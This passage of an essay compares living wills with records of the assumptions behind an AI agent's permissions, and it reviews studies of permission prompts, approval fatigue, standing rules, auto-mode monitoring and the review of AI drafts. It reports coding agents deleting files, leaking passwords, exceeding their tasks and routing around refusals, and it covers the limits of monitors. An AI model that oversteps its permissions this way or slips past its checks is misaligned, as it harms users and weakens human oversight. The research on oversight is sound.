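A patient can instead choose a proxy early and talk about her own values, without settling particular treatments. She might tell her daughter that she could accept being unable to walk but not being unable to recognise her family, and say how far her daughter may depart from this. The daughter also learns what sort of decisions to expect and what to ask the doctors. Fagerlin and Schneider doubt that general values can decide concrete cases, but Detering and colleagues found goals more useful to discuss than treatments for particular circumstances. Both could be right, because a statement of values may help a proxy who can discuss the case even though it is a poor instruction for a stranger.

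Detailed instructions make more sense when the decision is near, because the patient has less to predict and the staff have less to interpret. A patient with advanced lung disease can discuss the breathing failure she will probably have, and her doctor can turn her answer into a medical order that other staff carry out. In the United States, such orders are often called physician orders for life-sustaining treatment. Detering and colleagues cite evidence, though not from a randomised trial, that they improved care in nursing homes. They can't help a healthy person who is hit by a car, so a proxy is better preparation for her. In I.M. Matters' *Rethinking advance care planning* (2022), Meier similarly recommends concentrating on seriously ill people and asking them to choose a surrogate.

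### How far an AI agent's record resembles a living will

The freight manager's record has to meet much the same conditions as a living will. She has to write it, express it clearly and get it to the agent, which then has to recognise when one of her premises has failed. If her tripwire were "serious disruption at the port", the agent might keep deciding that the delay was not yet serious, much as doctors kept deciding that a patient was not yet dying. A tripwire of "port closed for more than 48 hours" would require less judgement from the agent.

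Some of the conditions are easier to meet for software. A living will can fail to reach the hospital, but the firm can make the agent load the record before every booking. The record is also mostly beliefs about the world, rather than wishes as in a living will. In the seventh week, the manager may feel differently about spending $3,200, but her feelings don't affect whether the insurer covers a carrier. The last column of the table, where she decides in advance what the agent should do when a premise fails, is the part of her record most like a living will.

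Ditto's result is also less discouraging for an agent than for a spouse. An agent that has just started working for the manager knows about as little of her unstated wishes as an emergency doctor knows of a new patient's, and reading a directive did help the emergency doctors. An agent with years of her correspondence might gain less.

The comparison fails mainly because the manager can usually answer a message the same afternoon, while a patient on a ventilator can't explain what she meant by "no hope". The manager's record therefore only needs to make the agent stop and ask in time, not predict what she would want after the insurance changes. Detailed advance instructions, including standing rules that permit a whole class of actions, are more useful when the answer would come too late, for example if a ship leaves at three in the morning.

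She could also name a colleague to decide for her during those hours. She would have to tell the colleague, explain the reason for the $5,000 limit, and give the agent the right phone number, because the hospital cases show how easily someone else ends up making the decision.

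## Permission prompts and standing rules for AI agents

When the manager is at her desk, the agent can ask her before it books. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way by default. Before running a command or changing a file, it showed a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny that one action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The agent can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans.

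Most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so someone who studied every one would still approve nearly all of them. An approval rate of 97% therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how rare serious commands may be. The company used its own model to classify about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its technology, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. The rise since then could mean that users have become more careless or that agents are better behaved.

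The contrast with plans isn't clear evidence of care either. A developer may reject a plan because she wants a different database or a smaller change, not because she noticed a danger. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most prompts in commercial products show only a command on a single line, while requests to approve a plan or a file edit include much more information. People may therefore approve commands because they aren't reading them, because the commands are fine, or because they can't tell whether the commands are fine.

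### A planted command

Testing whether people read permission prompts requires planting a command that a careful user would refuse. A research vendor working for Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

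Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline resembles the habituation measured with security warnings, but habituation explains only part of the failure, because about five testers in six approved the command even at the start. The students in the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues did much better at first, but they knew exactly what to refuse, whereas the testers had to recognise the danger for themselves. The decline may also be partly an artefact of the test. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

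There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to developers at work. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product. From August 2026, "auto mode", in which a separate model checks each action, replaced most prompts. The testers also worked in an environment the researchers had set up, so a destructive command threatened nothing they owned, and some may have assumed, correctly, that it would do no harm. They also knew less about the project than a developer knows about her own, where she can tell at a glance that a folder matters. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Developers protecting their own servers would probably have done better than the testers, but nobody has shown by how much.

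Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers refused only 6. Having testers check every command that auto mode cleared would therefore have stopped few more, at least if they paid no more attention than they did here.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as severe as damage to a live system, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the work they were doing, and another model graded the harm.

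Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if people review them more carefully than the testers did.

### What developers report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Asked a slightly different question later in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. The gap between the two answers is a reason to treat both with caution.

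The respondents were more consistent about when they check requests more carefully. About three quarters (76.6%) do so when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to let an agent read than do other things. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, and it fits the low overall rejection rate for prompts, but it works only if people can tell from a request that it is dangerous.

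A third of the respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. Anthropic calls the general problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The interviews suggest that tiredness is only one cause. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another said that if he had three hours to deliver, he would read nothing, test the result afterwards and ship it. A developer like that can still notice a warning but has decided that reading isn't worth the delay, so a brighter or more varied prompt wouldn't help much.

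Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure rather than a preference. They relied on self-reports from a sample recruited mainly through professional contacts and online communities, so their evidence is better for understanding how developers explain their habits than for measuring those habits.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) examined whether developers who carefully review their agents' code are also careful when approving agent actions. They surveyed 203 developers, after discarding nearly two thirds of submissions, mostly because the respondents had finished implausibly fast. Overall, 64% of the developers often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did, and the small difference between them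 and the other developers could easily be chance.

Developers' care over code doesn't carry over to the commands they approve, plausibly because code is what colleagues will read and what may break next month. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so a developer who concentrates on the code won't see the damage.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It seems unlikely that awareness made people careless, and heavy users probably differ in ways the adjustment missed. But the result gives little reason to think that training people about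 the dangers would make them read prompts.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve requests without scrutiny when an agent asked to access secrets, access regulated or personal data, change live systems, or run destructive commands. These developers may just be more careful, but a diff may also give them something concrete to check, which a bare command doesn't.

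### Watching instead of approving

Users seem to supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions use automatic approval for every action in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

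That reading is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by clicking "deny", which doesn't count as an interruption, so part of the increase may be refusals that users would previously have made that way. When Anthropic's model sorted the reasons for interruptions, the largest group (32%) was users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. People who stay with a product for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the beginning.

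Watching an agent also works better for catching misunderstandings, which unfold over minutes, than for stopping destructive commands such as deletions, which may take less than a second. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

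Some of the worst cases happen when nobody is watching or approving what the agent does. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including wiped drives and leaked passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 (some of them the same cases) the prompt didn't tell the user enough. Reading the prompt would therefore sometimes have been useless. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it authorises whatever code is in that file. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because nobody files a report when it goes well.

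Zhong and colleagues propose asking people less often and later. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent work freely on files but holds back its changes until the user has seen a list of them and accepts or discards them. During the work, it asks only about access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user, and the agents succeeded as often. However, people might not read the final list, and the freight agent couldn't use the method for bookings because a carrier won't treat a paid booking as provisional.

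### Rules that developers write

A principal can also answer a question once, with a standing rule. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written at least one rule permitting certain commands. Five per cent allow any command. Another 43% have rules such as "allow anything that runs in Python", which permits nearly as much, since a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off altogether.

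Users who write broad standing rules make the decision in advance, but they give up control by doing so. This is understandable if they wanted to stop an annoyance, since a narrow rule would have stopped only one kind of prompt and another would soon have appeared. When auto mode is on, Anthropic sets the broadest rules aside because they would otherwise let the commands most capable of harm skip the check.

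Narrow rules can fail too, because software usually applies them to the text of a command and not to its effect. A rule against the usual delete command leaves several other ways to delete a file, and Zhong and colleagues found agents using them. Rules also outlast the reasons for them. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

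### Three ways to supervise one day

Developers are unusual users, and none of these figures compares rules with prompts directly. Yan (2026) made that comparison in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an imaginary assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks the participant had supposedly set. The other seven were "overreach", actions beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the participant's private messages, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and posting publicly that the participant was travelling.

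One group approved or denied every action. In another, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting 8 run automatically and sending 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. The last group began by setting four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information. For each rule, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first, or never do it. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the rules and ran automatically.

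| | Approve each action | Model review | Four rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person got through. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

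The rules also did not clearly save time. People with rules spent about 13 seconds less on average than those who approved everything, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. Setting the rules took roughly half a minute, calculated by subtraction. Users would not have to repeat this step, so Yan expects savings to build up over a period longer than the experiment's one simulated day.

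### How the overreach got through

People only occasionally wrote careless rules that the assistant then exploited. Of the 140 rules the 35 participants set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories, which is almost the same as having no rules.

The group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. In all, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, about nine in ten of them because a participant had just approved a prompt.

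Participants with rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40% for those asked to approve every action and 46% for those with model review. Part of this difference arises because people who had set "never" for private information, and would probably have refused such requests, no longer got them. But that can't explain why the group with rules blocked less overreach overall, because the overall figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

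We can't tell from Yan's data why the participants who wrote rules approved more. They may have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk, so that a prompt seemed like a formality. They don't seem to have hurried, since they took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with about eight in the group that approved everything, although that group also saw more trivial requests. Some departed from their earlier views. Before the simulated day, everyone had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" but later set the rule to "ask", and in 24 of these the same person then approved the action. People who write living wills also change their minds, but these participants did so within about ten minutes.

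Participants with model review knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, and seven of their ten prompts were for overreach. They still approved nearly half of the overreach. Rarer and more pertinent prompts may therefore not be enough if they give no reason for the doubt. Yan's prompts described each action neutrally, whereas the browser warnings that most people heeded described the problem and recommended leaving.

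All three groups felt equally in control, so the feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

An action can be overreach in Yan's sense without being harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Every participant with an "ask" rule for messages approved it, as did 88% of those who had to approve each action, and most of them were probably glad of the help. If so, some of the 20 points reflects willingness to accept help. But people with rules also approved more of the intrusive requests, so that doesn't explain the whole difference. When the assistant asked to read their private messages, 17 of 23 agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that had to approve each action.

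The groups were small and not fully randomized. Few of the first 100 people to finish were in the group with rules, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. Without the later recruits, the gap is slightly larger, at 25 points, but it rests on only 16 people with rules. That shortage is a little worrying, because equal random assignment would seldom put 16 usable participants in one group and 44 in another. More people may have abandoned the version with rules, and those who stayed may have been more agreeable. Yan also compares three complete designs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing rules from the effects of timing or of these four particular categories.

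The categories were crude. A "never" rule for deletions would have blocked the removal of a duplicate itinerary, which the task required, so "ask" was a sensible answer and it is unfair to call everyone who chose it indecisive. But the crude categories don't fully explain the preference for "ask". Every private-information request in the experiment was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing the task required, yet 23 of the 35 still chose "ask", though they couldn't have known this in advance.

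Yan argues that choosing "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to agree, even though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". Showing users in advance which actions would need their approval under a rule might make this clearer. Yan also suggests that if someone keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could propose a narrower rule for that recipient, for the user to confirm.

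The findings of Salerno and colleagues point to a problem with Yan's advice. If people approve messages because they are tired, the software will propose a rule based on those approvals, and they may be just as tired when they confirm it. The proposal would be safer if it came at a quiet moment, with a list of what the rule would have allowed in the past month, though no one has tested that version either.

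Even a good rule needs software that can recognise which actions it covers. Yan built a prototype in which a language model sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The prototype failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan considers it too unreliable to be the only security boundary.

### Permissions and premises

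These studies all concern permissions, and none of the researchers tested a record of the assumptions behind them. They didn't ask participants what they were assuming, or make one of those assumptions false halfway through to see who noticed.

The freight manager's $5,000 limit already worked as a standing rule, and it let the uninsured booking through. If the agent had instead asked her each time, she would have seen a request in the seventh week to book a substitute carrier for $3,200, much like the requests of the previous six weeks. She could have read every word and still approved it. The testers in Anthropic's study missed a visibly dangerous command, but when a premise fails, the dangerous action may look exactly like the safe ones, so reading prompts more carefully wouldn't reveal it.

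The 13.6% figure also can't be used to predict how often she would ignore an alarm from an assumption record. Such an alarm should be much rarer than a permission prompt and could tell her what has changed, and both features seem to make people heed browser warnings. But she would still answer it with a click, possibly in a hurry, and Yan's participants who had model review approved a lot even when they knew the system had doubts.

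A few findings come close to the problem of premises. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace in order to change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. Its permission covered those changes, but the developer had expected it to keep to the task and hadn't written that down. The model behind auto mode makes a related mistake. In a test on 52 real cases where agents had gone too far, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history.

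Auto mode also has a setting that resembles a small assumption record. Users can list which websites, storage locations and internal services count as their own, and the model treats everything else as external. Each entry is an assumption, such as that the company still controls a certain storage location. If the company gives up that location, the entry becomes false and the agent may send confidential files there without asking. Anthropic supplies cautious defaults so that users don't have to add entries, and it has not published figures on how many people add them or keep them up to date.

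Yan's result applies most directly to the last column of the freight record, where the manager decides what the agent should do when a premise fails. If she writes only "ask me", she makes the same choice as most of Yan's participants, and the outcome depends on how she answers a prompt when she is busy. Her entry for insurance is better because the agent books only listed carriers until she replies, so the cargo stays insured even if she is slow or distracted.

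The record could also make the manager's refusals more useful. When a user or auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code looks for another way to finish the job, which is often what the user wants. One developer in the interviews refused several requests, then watched the agent continue by a different route and could not tell whether it was still respecting his limits. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the manager only denies a booking with one unlisted carrier, the agent may try another. If the agent knows she refused because the cargo would be uninsured, it can rule out all unlisted carriers.

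## AI agents that ask questions or draft the record themselves

The agent can rule out every unlisted carrier only if somebody has told it why the first refusal mattered, and the manager has little time to write it down. The agent could do most of this work by asking her a few questions or by drafting the record for her to correct. Commercial AI assistants already ask questions and draft plans, and researchers have started to measure how closely people check the results.

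### Two questions before an answer

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people each make three everyday decisions with the help of an AI assistant. One task was to choose a smart lock and arrange its installation. It had firm requirements, such as installation within a week, and some open preferences, such as whether to install the lock oneself or hire somebody. For half the participants, the assistant asked about two of the three open preferences before it answered. For the others, it answered at once, and the software picked the preferences at random.

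Each person saw three answers that the researchers had prepared in advance, and two of them broke one requirement. Someone who had chosen to fit the lock herself might get an answer that respected her choice but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. She could catch this by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

| | No questions | Two questions |
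|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed answers where the participant named the flaw | 38% | 30% |

Part of this is beneficial. Participants who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements better, and they asked for a different option out of personal preference in 11% of cases instead of 19%. Accepting a correct answer immediately also saves time.

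Participants accepted flawed answers more often when the assistant had asked about the part containing the flaw. They accepted these answers 60% of the time, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere and 39% among people who got no questions. Nearly all of the extra acceptance therefore came from the topics that the assistant had raised.

The freight manager could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the agent asks whether she prefers the cheapest substitute carrier or the fastest, and she picks the fastest. The agent then drafts the line "book the fastest available carrier; insurance covers all carriers", which puts a false premise next to her own choice. She has just answered a question about carriers, so she skims that line and reads the one about the port.

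Zheng and colleagues think much of this happens because people feel understood. In conversation, when one person asks a question and visibly takes up the answer, both can see that they understand each other well enough to move on. Someone who has said how she wants the lock fitted, and sees her choice in the assistant's response, may regard installation as settled even though nobody has discussed the delivery date. Participants' ratings fit this account. Those who had answered questions felt less need to double-check but didn't trust the assistant significantly more in general, so the questions seem to have changed how they saw the task rather than the assistant.

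The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't separate this explanation from a simpler one. The paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about also matched what the participant had just chosen, while the rest followed a random pick. People may look less critically at an option they like, whether or not they feel understood. Participants had also already read about those options, which could explain some of the faster reviewing. In a future experiment, the assistant could ask people questions and then ignore their answers, or give them the options they prefer without asking first.

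The rise from 39% to 52% also overstates how much less people noticed, since some participants who got no questions sent back a flawed answer because they wanted a different option, and never saw the flaw. Naming the flaw is a stricter measure, and its drop from 38% to 30% could be chance. In both groups the acceptance rate was more than 20 points higher for correct answers than for flawed ones, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer without making them clearly worse at telling the two apart. Better evidence of lost attention comes from within the group that got questions, where participants named the flaw in 23% of cases when they had been asked about the part containing it and in 37% when they hadn't.

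Participants didn't have to use the lock, and careful ones earned a bonus of only 20 pence, so people might check more when their own money is at stake. But the flaws in the main study were easier to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted an answer that broke a stated requirement and only one spotted an answer that contradicted its sources, so the main study used only broken requirements. A false premise about insurance is more like an answer that contradicts its sources, because the manager has to open the policy to find it.

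### Better answers and 45 surplus questions

Questions also prevent mistakes, and this benefit may well outweigh the attention they take up. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, tested this in topology optimisation, where software distributes a limited amount of material in a mechanical part so that the part bends as little as possible. An engineer describes the part in a written brief, an AI agent turns the brief into an exact specification, and a solver computes the shape. If the agent misreads the brief, the solver will still produce a polished design for the wrong problem.

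Yang and Wang wrote 50 briefs: 40 that were complete, seven that lacked a fact that mattered, and three that described problems the agent should refuse. They ran the same agent, OpenAI's Codex, under different rules about asking questions.

| What the agent could do | Right | Wrong but delivered as finished | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Tag each value with its source, never ask | 42 | 8 | 0 |
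| Ask freely | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Tag each value, ask only about those tagged "assumed" | 47 | 3 | 6 |

In five of the six misreadings in the first row, the agent guessed a missing fact. In the sixth, it added supports the brief hadn't requested. All six passed the system's automatic checks. One would have produced a part more than two and a half times as flexible as intended.

When the agent could ask freely, it corrected all six. But 45 of its 59 questions were about complete briefs, and it asked at least one question about 26 of those 40 briefs. Yang and Wang didn't check whether the briefs already answered these questions, so some of the 45 may have been reasonable. Even so, an engineer who had written everything down would have spent much of her time confirming it.

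One compromise is to let the agent ask only about what it has assumed. With this restriction, the agent stopped asking any questions about the complete briefs, but it got three specifications wrong that it had got right when it could ask freely. In those three cases, it had correctly tagged the doubtful items as assumptions but didn't ask about them.

The tags were also a poor warning by themselves. Without the option to ask, the agent tagged something as assumed in all eight of its wrong specifications, but it also did so in most of the right ones. A manager who sees "assumed" on nearly every draft will learn as little from it as Android users did from a permission warning that appeared for 90% of apps. Yang and Wang suggest requiring the agent to settle every assumption that would change the design before it releases anything, though they haven't tested this. The agent would also need a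 way to work out which assumptions those are.

A program that held the correct specifications answered the agent's questions in place of an engineer, and it supplied the missing fact when none of the agent's suggested readings matched. A real engineer may not know the answer, or may reply to the fortieth question without thinking. She would also have to review the finished specification, and Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that she might do this less carefully after so many questions. The perfect score is therefore an upper limit. The two researchers also judged the results themselves. When the second researcher reviewed 41 contested specifications again without seeing the first verdicts, the two agreed on 33.

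How much an agent asks depends heavily on the product. Anthropic's Claude Code, under similar instructions, asked seven questions on the same 50 briefs and got 46 right. In two of its four errors, it guessed a load that it could have asked about. In the other two, it mixed up units, and it wouldn't have asked about those mistakes because it hadn't detected them.

That last problem may be the most serious for an assumption record, because an agent can only ask about what it thinks of. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven language models interviewed a simulated client who wanted a website but had left many details out of the first description. The best model uncovered only 32% of the unstated requirements, and useful questions often came late in the conversation. Newer models may do better, but the simulated client had a list of its hidden requirements and only needed to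 be asked the right question, whereas the freight manager may not realise that she is relying on the insurance at all.

### What doctors miss in AI drafts

A draft can save a principal more effort than questions can. Yang and Wang estimate that an expert needs about 208 seconds to type a structured specification, but only 25 to paste an existing brief into an AI assistant and accept the changes it proposes. The 25 seconds don't include checking the specification against the brief, so they measure only how long rubber-stamping takes.

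Medicine has the best evidence on how people check AI drafts, because many hospitals now use AI to write replies to patients and notes on consultations. Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes a 2025 study in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four replies contained planted errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, one gave outdated vaccination advice, one understated the urgency of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

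The physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one physician caught all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty reply unedited. For each error, then, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the reply but left the error in. A hospital that checked only for edits would have counted these physicians as careful reviewers. Ninety per cent of all the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

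Fourteen of the 18 replies were fine, and the researchers suspect this made the physicians less watchful, as people tend to be with a system that is usually right. But the exercise was small and simulated, and the figures don't show how many mistakes the same physicians would have made writing the replies themselves.

Clinicians seem more reluctant to use the drafts with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials they seldom used them and nearly always had to edit them before sending. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the physicians in the simulation also edited drafts without finding the errors.

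Editing a draft takes up much of the time the draft is supposed to save. A New York University study, reported in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing the drafts might offset. Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that in a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations, the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) explains that the researchers compared AI replies with real ones from health professionals, so their result is probably an estimate of the editing doctors would need to do, not a measurement of doctors at work.

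Newer studies suggest that signers have many errors to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined notes from three AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and write it up for the clinician to sign. The study found at least one serious failure in 31.3% of the notes, often in the allergy and medicine information. AI models did the checking, and the result depended heavily on their instructions, with the share of suspected errors they confirmed ranging from 9.3% to 79.0%. The study did not test whether the clinicians who signed the notes would have noticed the errors.

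People may also edit text less when it is well written. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), academics edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI versions. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable, so perhaps those abstracts needed less fixing. But an assumption record can read well and still be false, and awkward wording would at least have made the manager stop.

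Omissions from the draft are even harder to notice. Biro and Ratwani describe a second test, in which physicians corrected 44 notes written by AI scribes. The researchers found 127 errors in these notes, most commonly omissions. A second AI system might not help much with omissions either. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. If the agent's draft listed the customer's solvency and the port but not the insurance, the manager would see two sensible rows and nothing to correct.

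### Making people think before they accept

Expertise only partly protects people from accepting bad suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This evidence suggests that the freight manager, who knows her business well, would still accept many false premises if the agent proposed them.

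Designers have therefore tried to make people think before they accept a suggestion. This technique, called "cognitive forcing", comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was wrong about a quarter of the time. In one version, people had to decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click to see it. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

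When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the comparison groups followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the cognitive forcing groups. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with forcing, but people who had no AI help got 49% of the same questions right. Forcing thus recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer an early commitment to a simple delay.

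Many people cite Buçinca and colleagues for a trade-off between making users think and having them like the system, but the study's evidence for it is indirect. Participants rated the designs that forced them to think as more complex. They trusted the system and wanted to use it only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. The trade-off appears mainly in correlations, since people who liked or trusted the system they used did worse when it was wrong. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking, which is a drawback in a tool meant to protect busy or reluctant reviewers.

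Results since then have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier research, including an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In that experiment, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

For the freight record, an early commitment could help the agent find omissions in its draft, an advantage the meal experiment couldn't show. Before revealing the draft, the agent could ask the manager for the most she could lose on one bad booking, and why. If she answers "$5,000, because the cargo is insured", the agent can compare her answer with its draft and point out that the draft doesn't mention insurance, so she doesn't have to spot the omission herself. The method fails if she answers only "$5,000", and nobody appears to have tested it on assumption records.

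Designers can also have the agent leave blanks. It might draft the premise about the port but leave the manager to fill in the length of closure. The most similar experiments withheld part of the AI's explanation or solution, so that people had to work out the rest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in earlier work. *AI Watchdog* cites a less encouraging result, in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. A blank requires the manager to type something, but the manager may still not think about it, just as the Australian building workers often filled in their cards days before they saw the site.

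Another remedy is to show what the agent considered and rejected. Next to "insurance covers any substitute carrier", the agent could write that it ruled out "insurance covers only listed carriers" because last year's policy contained no list. The manager can then judge a specific reason, and might remember that the policy is up for renewal. Ghosh and colleagues report that explanations that contrast the AI's choice with a plausible alternative have also reduced overreliance, though those experiments mostly concerned single recommendations rather than long documents. Showing options may not be enough by itself. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, every question gave two options, each with a benefit and a drawback, and people still checked the resulting answers less.

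The closest test of an assumption record is an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues in which 214 people used AI for writing tasks. The assistant produced a plan and a draft, and three groups had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One group identified assumptions behind the plan, another said how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third did both. A control group answered no questions.

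The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase the mental effort participants reported. Asking both sets of questions may have been useless or even harmful. But participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chose between the designs by user ratings would probably pick the weaker one.

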